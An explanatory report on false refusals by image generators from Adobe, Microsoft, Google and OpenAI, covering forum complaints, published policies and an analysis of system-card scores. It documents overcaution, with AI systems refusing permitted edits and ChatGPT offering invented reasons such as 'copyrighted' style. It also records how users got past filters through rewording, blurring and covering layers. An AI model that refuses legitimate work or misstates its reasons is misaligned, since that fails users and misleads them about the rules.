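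On 23 May 2023, someone complained on Adobe's forum that Photoshop's Generative Fill had completed the ears of a woman in a rabbit costume but would not extend her stockinged legs. The thread, *P: Generated images violate user guidelines*, grew to 1,382 replies and 214,000 views. A wedding photographer who often replaced blinking eyes and repositioned feet got violation notices for the prompts "remove eyes" and "remove foot". Someone else got one while filling in a blank patch of wall. A photographer who wanted an Egyptian background found that Photoshop allowed prompts naming the gods Ra and Osiris but blocked the Temple of Isis, presumably because Isis is also a name for the Islamic State.

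The wording of the prompt was part of the problem. An Adobe technician watched over a shared screen as one customer was again refused a hand holding a cigar. The technician then typed "Place cigar in hand", which worked, and said Adobe knew about the problem with phrasing. In July, users in the same thread reported that "Make leg straight" brought a warning but "Straighten leg" didn't, and that "swimming costume" was safer than "swimwear".

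Word matching doesn't explain every refusal, however. A prompt for a woman in "swimwear" worked once and failed the next time. Another user could not use Generative Fill on a picture of two women in swimsuits until she blurred them. She then pasted the sharp versions back on top. This suggests that Adobe was also checking the photograph around the selected area, the finished result, or both. A check on the result might even explain the blank wall case. The model produces a different image at each attempt, and one customer reported getting semi-naked women without asking for them. If the model added one to the wall, the filter was right to block the image, but the customer would have seen only an accusation. Nobody outside Adobe could confirm this, because they could not see the blocked image.

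Users disagreed over whether Adobe was right to be cautious. In the August posts, a contributor called rayek.elfin defended the company, arguing that people had always been able to paint or import what they liked in Photoshop, but now Adobe's own model was supplying the imagery from its servers. The contributor added that schools used the program, that a court might hold Adobe partly responsible for a fraud, and that newspapers would certainly mention it in any story about fake celebrity nudes. A critic replied that nobody sues the makers of oil paint over an obscene portrait, and that Photoshop had helped people fake photographs for decades. The defence is the stronger argument where Adobe's model draws the offending part, but it doesn't justify refusing to generate a bridegroom's foot.

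Another user, a software engineer, complained that nothing had changed after three months and 43 pages of posts. He was sure that Adobe would act quickly if the tool began producing indecent pictures. Others told him to be patient because the tool was a test version.

Adobe adjusted the filters on 7 November 2023. A staff member wrote in the thread that customers should see fewer errors "on or near skin-tone areas", which fits the many complaints about legs and swimsuits. Adobe's *Updates to issues encountered while generating images (User Guidelines Violations)* (2023) described the new filters as "less overly-sensitive" and opened a new thread for remaining problems. It gave no refusal figures from before or after the change.

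Users posted similar complaints in the new thread. In June 2024, one user found that an edit worked in the regular Photoshop but not in the test version, and feared that the stricter behaviour would spread. In July, a photographer could not fill in a white backdrop around a clothed woman's bare legs. In August, a user editing pictures of classical statues painted bikinis on them, but this did not help. When Generative Fill eventually did add armour to a statue, half of the breastplates had huge metal nipples. In January 2025, an architectural designer in Rome reported that Adobe's filters treated any part of an ancient sculpture as nudity.

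For a while, photographers could also get around the filter by covering a model's torso on a separate layer, extending the background and then deleting the cover. By November 2024, this had stopped working for at least two of them. They concluded that Adobe had begun to check every layer, which is plausible but only a guess. By then, two other customers had reported that Adobe had restricted their access to its image generator altogether for supposed violations.

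Judging by Adobe's current rules, which date from May 2026 and ban "pornographic material or explicit nudity", most of these refusals were false. The rules don't prohibit a picture of a man in swimming shorts, though a nude Venus is more debatable. A complaint thread can't show how often the filter made such mistakes. One user was certain that all 30 million members of Adobe's community saw the warning several times a day, and another replied that some Photoshop users might never see it.

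### DALL·E 3 with Microsoft's filters

Adobe was filtering its own model, while Microsoft's Bing Image Creator used DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had made and also offered in ChatGPT. In October 2023, Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Microsoft ran "their own safety mitigations." The two products could therefore refuse different requests even though they used the same model.

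Microsoft's filters were already puzzling people in September. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that Bing refused prompts containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", even one for Caesar petting a cat, but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius". It also refused Hitler and Stalin but drew Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler. A blocklist of full names would produce these results, although nobody explained why the two Romans would be on it. Microsoft said it was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that could be harmful "even if not perceived that way".

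Microsoft announced the general release of DALL-E 3 in *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!* and promised a moderation system trained to avoid nudity, violence and hate speech. Within days, people were using Bing to make pictures of Mickey Mouse carrying out the 11 September 2001 attacks. Microsoft then tightened the filters. In Windows Central's *Bing Dall-E 3 image creation was great for a few days*, Jez Corden wrote that he had made cartoonish zombie scenes one week and could not make them the next. Bing also refused his prompt "man breaks server rack with a sledgehammer", and it locked another user out over a prompt for a cat in a cowboy hat and boots.

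Bing even blocked subjects it had chosen itself. Corden found that it refused about 30% of the suggestions from its own "Surprise me" button. The percentage is rough because he didn't report how often he pressed the button, but no user's wording could have caused these refusals. Neowin's *Microsoft is looking into some aggressive content filtering in Bing Image Creator* quotes a reply to one complaint on 8 October from Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Windows and web division: "This is weird - checking". Three days later, he said that the company was improving the moderation system, according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*. The OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) records that by mid-November Microsoft was restricting the tool again, this time because users had made posters in the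 style of Disney films.

Despite these refusals, the filters let through much worse content. In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram group whose members used Designer, a Microsoft graphics tool that also ran on DALL·E 3. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that Microsoft then added protections, including stronger filtering of text prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Microsoft's services agreement already prohibited using its tools for pornography, as VentureBeat pointed out, so the new protections enforced an existing policy.

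Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, said he had foreseen this. According to his timeline, which GeekWire published, he reported a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards to his superiors on 1 December 2023. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which didn't answer, and on 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw the model. His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted the post deleted, and he deleted it. After the Swift images appeared, he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated and that his technique did not get past their filters.

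In March, Jones made a different criticism in letters to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection agency) and to Microsoft's board. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes his warning that the tool could add harmful content "despite a benign request from the user". The prompt "car accident", for instance, sometimes produced a sexualised woman among the wreckage. Jones added that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of these problems. If so, Microsoft's filters were at fault as well as the model.

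Microsoft used a prompt filter, which is a poor remedy for this kind of fault because the prompt is harmless. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported two days later that the tool now refused "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), phrases that had reportedly led to disturbing pictures. The tool also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*, even the misspelling "pro choce" no longer worked. The filter made those pictures harder to produce, but it also made it harder to create a leaflet for either side of the abortion debate, and users could still generate violent car crashes. To remove the unwanted pictures while still accepting the phrases, Microsoft would have needed a better output filter or a better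 model.

### A worse model or a stricter filter?

On 18 December 2024, Microsoft announced PR16, a new version of DALL·E 3 for Bing that was supposed to make better pictures twice as fast. Windows Latest, a news site about Microsoft products, had already heard from users who found Bing "borderline unusable". In its headings, the site attributed all their complaints to both censorship and falling quality.

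Many users complained that faces had become lifeless, lighting was worse and photographs looked like cartoons. A filter that only accepts or rejects pictures can't change how the accepted ones look, so the new model is the more likely cause. Other complaints were plainly about filtering. For example, a prompt for an anime character with "short black hair" triggered a content warning. Users also believed that when a prompt hinted at violence, Bing replaced its words with ones about kindness and belonging. If they were right, Bing was rewriting prompts, and users could easily have mistaken the results for a decline in the model. One user said he would rather have an honest block than be mocked with "kindergarten images". Bing also drew dogs that nobody had asked for, possibly because of rewriting or an ordinary fault.

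Windows Latest showed portraits from before and after the update, so the evidence that pictures got worse is fairly good. It gave only recent examples of blocked prompts, which show that the filter was making mistakes in December, as it had in October 2023, but not that PR16 made it stricter.

Microsoft agreed to restore the earlier model after users complained. Goodwin's *Microsoft reverts Bing Image Creator update amid complaints* quotes Jordi Ribas, the company's head of search, as saying that his team had reproduced "some of the issues" and would go back to the previous version, PR13. Microsoft's own tests had rated the update, PR16, "a bit better on average", according to Neowin's *Microsoft rolls back Bing Image Creator's Dall-E 3 upgrade after user backlash*. A model that improves slightly on most prompts but gets much worse at realistic portraits could still score better on average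 and anger the people who make those portraits.

Ribas didn't mention filters in his statement, and restoring an old model doesn't by itself restore old filter settings. Windows Latest's *Bing Image Creator DALL-E 3 PR16* (2025) nevertheless called PR13 the "less restricted" version. The rollback was also slow. It had been running for over a week when Ribas wrote on 8 January, and he expected it to take another two or three. Copilot Pro subscribers already had the old model back, but other users had to wait or subscribe.

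### Gemini stops drawing people

Google went further than any of these companies by suspending Gemini's ability to generate images of people on 22 February 2024, about three weeks after introducing it. Users had been sharing historically inaccurate pictures that, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, often downplayed or ignored white people. The most notorious showed people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms.

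The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The company's aim, as he describes it, sounds reasonable. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request for a white veterinarian or for people in a particular historical setting.

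Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. It could have been further training, or standing instructions that made Gemini add words to each request. Either could fail in the way he describes. For example, a system might add "of various ethnicities" whenever a prompt mentions people. This would improve the images for "football players" but make those for "German soldiers in 1943" historically inaccurate, because the rule applies even when the prompt already establishes who the people are. A filter might not catch the error, since a soldier in uniform is neither violent nor indecent.

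The other fault, Raghavan wrote, was that Gemini had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had refused some harmless prompts entirely because it wrongly classified them as sensitive. He said Google had never wanted it to refuse to draw any particular group. "Over time" might refer to development before the launch or to the three weeks afterwards. If it refers to those three weeks, Gemini had already become more restrictive before Google announced any restriction.

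The diversity tuning that produced the pictures of soldiers and the refusals of harmless prompts needed separate fixes. Google could have left the feature running while it worked on both, but it blocked every picture of a person, including the great majority that nobody had complained about. A suspension is easy to carry out and prevents new embarrassing pictures. The following week, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Gemini's bias "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024). He promised better launch procedures and more testing.

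On 28 August 2024, after six months of repairs, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Gemini would regain the ability to generate images of people over the following days. The feature would use a new model, Imagen 3, and would be available first to paying customers and only in English. Google said it had made technical improvements and expanded its tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. 9to5Google reported that Gemini would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals, children, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

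Free users got Imagen 3 that autumn but couldn't use it to generate images of people. TechRadar's *Google Gemini’s new AI image generator just rolled out to everyone* noted that this required a subscription at $19.99 a month. Free users began to get the feature around February 2025, a year after the suspension, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

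## OpenAI loosens its image rules and users report new refusals, 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into the language model GPT-4o, and relaxed many of its rules to allow several kinds of picture that DALL·E had refused. The same day, users began running into refusals that contradicted the new rules. The change came about a month after Google began letting Gemini's free users make pictures of people again.

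### What ChatGPT would now draw

With DALL·E, OpenAI had tried to block all pictures of public figures. ChatGPT would now draw adult public figures, under the same limits as uploaded photographs of real people, and any of them could opt out. OpenAI expected this to help with teaching, history, satire and political speech. It also permitted hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral pictures that didn't "clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas", and it became more lenient about violence in art and fiction.

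ChatGPT had also previously refused to make someone's eyes look more Asian or to make someone heavier. TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT's safeguards around image creation* reported that the new generator carried out such requests.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the changes in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI was replacing "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" with a more precise approach focused on real-world harm. She argued that refusing to make someone look more Asian had implied that looking Asian was offensive. In such cases, she and her colleagues had asked whether they feared actual harm or merely disliked the picture.

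She also argued that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, because after every launch users had come up with uses that OpenAI's staff had never imagined. Willison (2025) singled this out as the point that resonated with him.

Jang also thought that companies track the harm from a picture more carefully than the loss from a refusal. Her colleagues often caught themselves asking whether anyone needed better memes when people could use memes to hurt others. She considered the question flawed because small, everyday pleasures should not have to be justified against a hypothetical worst case. When a picture that a provider allowed hurts someone, the victim can be identified, but nobody records the jokes and lessons that are never made because a provider refused. Some people call such losses "invisible graveyards", a phrase she found too morbid. She preferred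 a remark that her colleague Jason Kwon had passed on to her: ships are safest in harbour and "the safest model is the one that refuses everything", but neither is built for that.

Jang is right that refusals have downsides that companies tend to overlook, but she doesn't show how large they are. Some of the harm from permissive rules also goes uncounted. OpenAI acknowledged that people might use the generator to bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise. Permissive rules can also benefit the user who enjoys a meme while harming the person it insults.

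The opt-out is a partial answer to this. Jang said it was meant to avoid ruling on who is "important enough" for protection, and that it was open to anyone the models could depict. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, offered the opt-out form to public figures. Everyone else was covered by a rule against editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent. A filter that can recognise a face in an uploaded photograph still can't tell whether the person agreed to the edit.

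TechCrunch pointed out that the timing suited OpenAI politically. American conservatives had complained for years about censorship by AI companies, and earlier that month Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, had questioned OpenAI, Google and others about possible collusion with the Biden administration. OpenAI had already denied any political motive for loosening its moderation. It cited a "long-held belief in giving users more control" and said its technology was only now good enough to handle sensitive subjects.

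### What it still refused

OpenAI kept its bans on sexual images of children, sexual deepfakes, erotic pictures, extremist propaganda and instructions for making weapons. It applied stricter limits on nudity and gore when a request involved a real person, and it tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18.

Jang wrote that OpenAI had decided to "play it safe" with images of children. ChatGPT would generate a photorealistic image of an invented child from a text prompt, but it would not edit an uploaded photograph of a child. TechCrunch noted that the new generator had more safeguards around children than DALL·E 3.

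OpenAI also announced that it had "added a refusal" for requests to imitate a living artist. The same words were in DALL·E 3's 2023 system card, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, so the restriction was not new. Users could imitate dead artists, and that week Ina Fried of Axios turned pictures into imitations of Van Gogh, Keith Haring and LeRoy Neiman, among other things.

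### Two scores in the system card

OpenAI tested its safeguards on three sets of prompts before the launch. The first came from outside testers who tried to make the system produce forbidden pictures, sometimes using tricks to evade the filters. Software generated the second, and the third consisted of text prompts meant to resemble real use. OpenAI ran each set through the prompt and output filters alone, then again with chat-model refusals added.

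It reported two scores, "not unsafe" for avoiding missed violations and "not over-refused" for avoiding false refusals. A perfect system would score 1 on both.

| Prompts | Safeguards | Not unsafe | Not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Human testers | Filters and chat-model refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Software-generated | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
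| Software-generated | Filters and chat-model refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic | Filters and chat-model refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the human testers' prompts, chat-model refusals cut missed violations from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised false refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI didn't give the denominator for either rate, so readers can't judge whether that was a good trade. It said only that the rates measure whether the system produces output that violates policy and whether it refuses a request that complies with policy.

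If both scores are calculated over all conversations in the test, adding chat-model refusals stopped 16 violations and caused 85 false refusals per 1,000 conversations, or about five false refusals for each violation stopped. But if "not unsafe" counts only forbidden requests and "not over-refused" counts only permitted ones, the trade-off depends on how many of each the test included. With 800 forbidden requests and 200 permitted ones, the chat model would have stopped about 13 violations and caused 17 false refusals. With 200 forbidden and 800 permitted, it would have stopped about 3 violations and caused 68 false refusals.

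The card's breakdown by subject doesn't answer the question. OpenAI listed 25 examples from human testers under instructions for illicit activities and reported scores of 0.999 and 0.959. No whole number of successes out of 25 or fewer examples gives either score (24 out of 25 is 0.960), so OpenAI must have calculated them some other way, perhaps by running every example many times and averaging the results.

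On the realistic prompts, false refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the human testers worked close to the limits of the policy, where permitted requests look most like forbidden ones. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 20% of permitted requests that are close to the limit and 0.5% of ordinary ones. It would then wrongly refuse about 14% of all permitted requests in a test where 70% of them are close to the limit, but only about 0.7% in a test where 1% are. These rates are invented, but they show that the same safeguards can produce both of OpenAI's results. The human testers' prompts were also whole conversations, so an earlier attempt at something forbidden could have made the chat model more likely to refuse a harmless request that followed.

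The score close to 1 for avoiding wrongful refusals may be a result of how OpenAI chose the prompts. The realistic prompts got the worst "not unsafe" score of the three sets, with violations at around 7%, which seems too high for the pictures people ordinarily make with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had chosen the examples from across its safety categories, so the set may have contained many forbidden requests. If it did, and if OpenAI counted wrongful refusals as a share of all the prompts, a score close to 1 was almost guaranteed, because there were few permitted requests for the system to refuse wrongly.

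Even on the favourable reading, the 0.7% figure applies only to text prompts. People also uploaded photographs to edit, and many of the later complaints were about edits.

The scores by subject help explain who complained. On the human testers' prompts about violence, abuse and hate, adding chat-model refusals lowered the "not over-refused" score from 0.917 to 0.795. For erotic content, the score fell only from 0.912 to 0.884. So the chat model was particularly overcautious about violence, which OpenAI's rules now generally allowed in fiction. Novelists and game designers would have noticed these refusals more than people making party invitations.

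OpenAI has since stated its denominators more clearly, for instance in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, but neither that card nor the one for version 2.5 gives a false-refusal score.

### Adults who look young

To enforce its ban on editing photographs of children, OpenAI built a classifier that predicts whether each uploaded picture shows a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult, or no photorealistic person. A picture with both a child and an adult counts as showing a child.

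On a test set of almost 4,000 pictures, the classifier recognised 97% of those that showed a photorealistic child (a recall of 0.97). Its precision was 0.80, so 20% of the pictures it labelled "child" were something else. OpenAI listed 1,113 pictures of children, so the classifier must have recognised about 1,080 of them, missed 33, and labelled about 270 other pictures "child" by mistake.

Many of those 270 mistakes were probably pictures of adults. The test set had 919 photorealistic pictures of adults, and the classifier labelled 77.6% of them correctly and put the other 206 in other groups. It therefore mislabelled at most 22% of the adults as children. Even if it did so with all 206, at least 64 of the 270 mistakes must have been something else, such as realistic drawings.

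OpenAI had tuned the classifier to err toward labeling adults as children, and these mistakes would make up a larger share of its blocks in ordinary use than in the test. The test set contained more children than adults, while the people who upload selfies to ChatGPT are presumably mostly adults. Suppose 1,000 uploaded photographs show 900 adults and 100 children, and the classifier mislabels a fifth of the adults and correctly identifies 97 of the children. It would block 180 adults and 97 children, so nearly two thirds of the people blocked would be adults. The real share could be lower if OpenAI deliberately included many young-looking adults in its test.

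OpenAI bans all edits to photographs of children, not just indecent ones, so an adult whom the classifier mistakes for a child cannot even add a hat to their photograph. Parents who upload a family photograph get the same refusal, but in their case the system is working as OpenAI intended. A user of OpenAI's forum complained about this and pointed out that a rival, Fotor, accepts pictures of people's children. A more accurate classifier would not resolve that complaint, because the user objects to the rule itself.

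### Studio Ghibli

OpenAI acknowledged a false refusal within hours of the launch. Someone on X showed that ChatGPT would draw "sexy men" but not "sexy women", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "That's a bug, should be allowed, will fix," according to NDTV. Two days later Altman said "we are refusing some generations that should be allowed", according to TechRadar's *'Our GPUs are melting'*. He said the company was fixing these refusals as fast as it could, but didn't specify which requests were affected.

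By then, many people wanted to know whether he meant Studio Ghibli. Since the day after the launch, ChatGPT users had been redrawing photographs and memes in the style of the Japanese studio that made *Spirited Away*. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes an entrepreneur in Germany who liked the picture of his cat so much that he considered hanging it on the wall. Altman used a Ghibli-style portrait of himself as his profile picture on X.

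Some users then found that ChatGPT refused to make Studio Ghibli-style images. *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Studio Ghibli-Style Images After Trend Goes Viral* reports that when Landymore asked ChatGPT about restrictions, it replied that Ghibli's style was "copyrighted". When Landymore asked OpenAI whether it had added a block, a spokesperson didn't answer the question but repeated the company's statement that it prevents imitations of individual living artists and permits "broader studio styles".

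The evidence is against a deliberate block. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some Ghibli requests produced a copyright warning and others produced the picture. The Decoder suggested that the warnings came from the language model's own behaviour rather than an intentional rule. In Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines*, Fried similarly reported that ChatGPT turned many people into characters from *The Simpsons* and refused only once, on copyright grounds. A simple list of banned names would have blocked every request. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one attempt and accept it on the next.

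ChatGPT's explanation was also legally weak. Copyright does not generally protect a style, as the lawyer Josh Weigensberg told O'Brien and Parvini, though he added that a picture might still copy specific elements of a film. He also questioned whether OpenAI had permission to train its model on Ghibli's work. OpenAI didn't respond when the reporters asked whether it had a licence.

OpenAI's distinction between living artists' names and studios' names was easy to apply, but it did little for an artist whose studio is famous for one person's work. Hayao Miyazaki, who was 84, co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed most of its best-known films, so most people associate the Ghibli style with him. OpenAI's image generator was supposed to refuse a prompt that named Miyazaki but accept one that named Ghibli, which would produce much the same picture. In 2016, after seeing a demonstration of AI animation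 in which a body dragged itself along by its head, Miyazaki had said he would never want to use such technology in his work. Karla Ortiz, an artist who was suing other makers of image generators, accused OpenAI of exploiting Ghibli's name and reputation to advertise its products.

### Old rules in a new system

Around the same time, ChatGPT refused to make a cartoon of Donald Trump for GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, replying that it couldn't create images of real people, including public figures. OpenAI had just abandoned that rule, which it had applied to DALL·E.

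The reporter then asked for someone "resembling Donald Trump but not exactly like him" and got a picture of Trump with a slightly wider face. After further requests, the system made the picture look like a photograph and showed Trump falling down some steps. GZERO Media took this as proof that the safeguards were weak. But OpenAI now allowed pictures of Trump, so refusing the cartoon was the system's first mistake. The picture of the fall is more serious because somebody could pass it off as news. OpenAI prohibited using its pictures to mislead people, but a filter that checks only the picture can't detect what the user will do with it.

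In *Feedback on the New Image Generation System*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum from around the beginning of April, one participant had asked for a demoness with slightly paler skin. ChatGPT refused, although it had allowed this the night before, and said that changes to skin tone were "tightly restricted". Jang had given refusals of this kind as an example of what OpenAI was leaving behind. Another user in the discussion wrote that ChatGPT still seemed to treat the old policy as in force, even when shown the new one, which would fit this case. Perhaps OpenAI had not fully retrained the chat model on the new rules, though it didn't confirm this.

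ChatGPT's explanations of its refusals aren't good evidence about the rules. A chatbot asked to justify a refusal will produce something plausible, and OpenAI's system card doesn't say whether the chat model receives the filters' reasons for blocking a picture. In *Content Policies are downright crippling!*, a user described ChatGPT suggesting a prompt, offering to draw it and then reporting that it violated the content policies. Asked what was wrong with the prompt, ChatGPT could only guess. *GPT 4o Image Generation Feedback for Content Violation Handling* describes a subscriber who used ChatGPT to picture herself in different outfits and make-up, and got violation notices even for pictures it had suggested. This makes sense if the filters work separately from the chat model.

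Many refusals seem to have come from the output filter. Fried watched ChatGPT draw most of a picture before blocking it. The pictures she lost this way or to other refusals included a magazine cover declaring her mother-in-law the oldest woman to win the Indy 500 and a cartoon of cartoonists with signs reading "AI stole my job". A forum user estimated that 90% of his blocked pictures were already complete. He found it especially annoying to wait for a picture, see that it was perfect and then lose it.

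### Gym clothes, invented races and dead writers

The most detailed complaint on the forum was about clothing. One user in *Content Policies are downright crippling!* had worked out by trial and error what the generator would accept. It would draw an invented person in a sports bra or bikini, but if the user uploaded a photograph of someone, it often rejected shorts and might refuse to show the person running because of what they were already wearing. The user claimed to have examples of refusals caused by bare shins.

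OpenAI had announced stricter limits for pictures of real people, so some difference between the two cases was intended. But those limits concerned nudity and graphic violence, not shins. The user said editing had worked "just fine" until an update on 1 April. The same list and date appear in identical wording in *Image Generation*, a separate discussion, so both reports probably come from one person. The user also complained that OpenAI charged developers for blocked attempts.

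Storytellers complained about refusals involving violence and danger, as the system card's scores would suggest. The person who started *Content Policies are downright crippling!* wanted six board-game figures of a "survivor girl" in a ragged science-fiction outfit. ChatGPT also refused a scene of one child pulling another out of a magic portal. Others had trouble with the word "kiss", and someone writing an educational story about children visiting famous places could not get realistic illustrations of the children. OpenAI's published rules allowed photorealistic children in pictures made from text, so this was a false refusal if the user had not uploaded a photograph.

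Original characters are a harder case. In *Image Generation Policy Limits My Creative Freedom*, an autistic man from the Netherlands explained that he could neither draw nor form pictures in his mind, and that ChatGPT was the only way he could see the fantasy world he had spent years inventing. He wrote more than a dozen posts, partly with ChatGPT's help, as the refusals continued. His characters were his own, but some belonged to races from existing works, such as the Saiyans from the Japanese series *Dragon Ball*. OpenAI prohibited infringement of other people's intellectual property, so not all of these refusals were clearly mistaken. He still lost far more from them than someone who could draw would have, and Jang said that this sort of loss goes uncounted.

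In *Image Generation Policy Blocks Are Undermining Literary Creative Work*, Frank describes using ChatGPT to make pictures of Edgar Allan Poe and the occultist Aleister Crowley for an experimental novel. ChatGPT produced them for months, then began consistently blocking prompts that named either man. He concluded that the policy had changed without clear documentation. However, in its written policy, OpenAI still stated in July 2025 that the generator could depict many public figures from a text prompt. A change in enforcement is therefore a better explanation than a change in policy, assuming that nothing else in his prompts caused the blocks.

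After the release of GPT-5, a user complained in the discussion *OpenAI's Image Generation Is Becoming Useless* that ChatGPT rejected a wooden ship at night "every time". Another user tried the prompt and it worked. The first user eventually posted a full transcript, which showed that the blocked prompt ended with a request for the style of Frank Miller, a living comics artist. OpenAI had said from the beginning that it would refuse requests for a living artist's style. The user also claimed that describing Miller's style without naming him caused refusals, but the transcript didn't include an example.

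Some other complaints are just as hard to believe as written. In *TO OPENAI*, a customer paying $200 a month listed "Fluffy Bunny" among the blocked prompts, and someone classifying roses reported a refusal for a "high tea rose". OpenAI has no rule against rabbits or roses. Perhaps these users left something out, like the man with the ship. But several people on the forum noticed that after one refusal, ChatGPT would refuse almost anything in the same conversation, including a feather. The chat model reads the whole conversation before it answers, so one refusal could plausibly lead to more. Starting a new conversation often seemed to help.

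### Had OpenAI tightened the rules again?

Many forum users believed that OpenAI had tightened its rules again without announcing it. A man illustrating a fairy tale wrote that almost nothing worked on a Thursday, though everything had worked the day before. A popular theory was that OpenAI was blocking harmless pictures to save computing power. Altman had said that the company's GPUs, the chips that run its models, were "melting" under the demand.

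The theory doesn't fit what the same users described, because blocking a picture after drawing it doesn't save any computing power. OpenAI had also announced a more effective way to save it, which was to limit how many pictures people could make, with a planned allowance of three a day for free users.

Official records don't show whether OpenAI reversed the loosening it made in March. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) lists revisions on 29 January and 29 October 2025 and none in between. Since the changelog omits the March loosening, OpenAI could also have tightened its image rules that spring without adding an entry. Or it could have adjusted a filter without changing any written rule.

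One participant in *Feedback on the New Image Generation System* retried two prompts that ChatGPT had rejected for other people, and both worked. He took this to mean that OpenAI was reading the complaints and lifting restrictions, which would fit Altman's promise of fixes. Another user replied that the prompts had probably worked because he ran them in a new conversation on a different account. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to run the same prompts repeatedly, in new conversations, before and after the supposed change.

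## Limits on copyrighted characters and real people's likenesses, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI also tightened the rules for Sora 2, which makes short videos from written prompts, and this time Altman announced the change himself. OpenAI had released Sora 2 at the end of September with an app, Sora, where people could share their videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes layers of safeguards much like those around ChatGPT's image generator.

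### Sora 2 reverses its default

OpenAI's Sora app was invite-only, but it reached the top of Apple's App Store in two days. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Sora Is in Serious Trouble*, people used it to make whole episodes of *South Park* and to show SpongeBob SquarePants cooking crystal meth. Other videos showed SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and Sam Altman putting Pikachus on the grill.

OpenAI had deliberately let Sora depict famous characters unless their owners opted out. A studio had to make a separate request each time rather than opt out for its whole catalogue at once, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. By contrast, users could put a living person in a video only if that person had recorded a short clip for the purpose and given permission.

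On 3 October, Altman announced that OpenAI would move towards the same opt-in rule for characters. In a post that Cartoon Brew reprinted in full, he promised rights holders "more granular control" over how people could use their characters, "including not at all". He proposed sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used. He also warned that some "edge cases" would get through the filters, and said OpenAI would eventually apply what it learned from Sora to all its products.

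Altman had written that the changes would come "soon", and users noticed them the next day. Sora refused a reporter's request for "Dracula hanging out in Paris" with the message "This content may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content", according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. Sora also refused requests for Winnie the Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the Mickey Mouse of 1928, though both are in the public domain.

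A Reddit thread asking whether Sora's content policy had changed drew almost 300 replies. One user estimated that Sora was now blocking 90% of his requests, and another had cancelled a ChatGPT subscription. Others protested by making Sora videos. In one, Martin Luther King Jr. said he had a dream that Sora would stop being so strict, and in others the television painter Bob Ross got a copyright violation on his canvas. 404 Media found that videos complaining about the missing characters had become some of the most popular in the app.

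One user quoted by Tangermann thought it was typical of OpenAI to "let people have fun for a day or two" and then start censoring. Steven Stein, an entertainment lawyer, made a similar criticism from the copyright owners' side, telling TheWrap that AI companies prefer begging for forgiveness to asking for permission. Both criticisms had some merit, since OpenAI got a week of heavy publicity from characters it didn't own, then disappointed the people who had come for them. By the second week, the app was rated 2.9 stars in the App Store, though some of the low ratings may have come from people annoyed at not having an invitation.

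The studios weren't satisfied either. Disney wrote to OpenAI that copyright law did not require Disney to "opt out" of anything. Warner Bros. Discovery complained that users could still generate characters from *Rick and Morty*, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, called for "immediate and decisive action". TheWrap's reporter easily made a dancing Godzilla and a *Star Wars* chase with TIE fighters.

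### Videos of dead people

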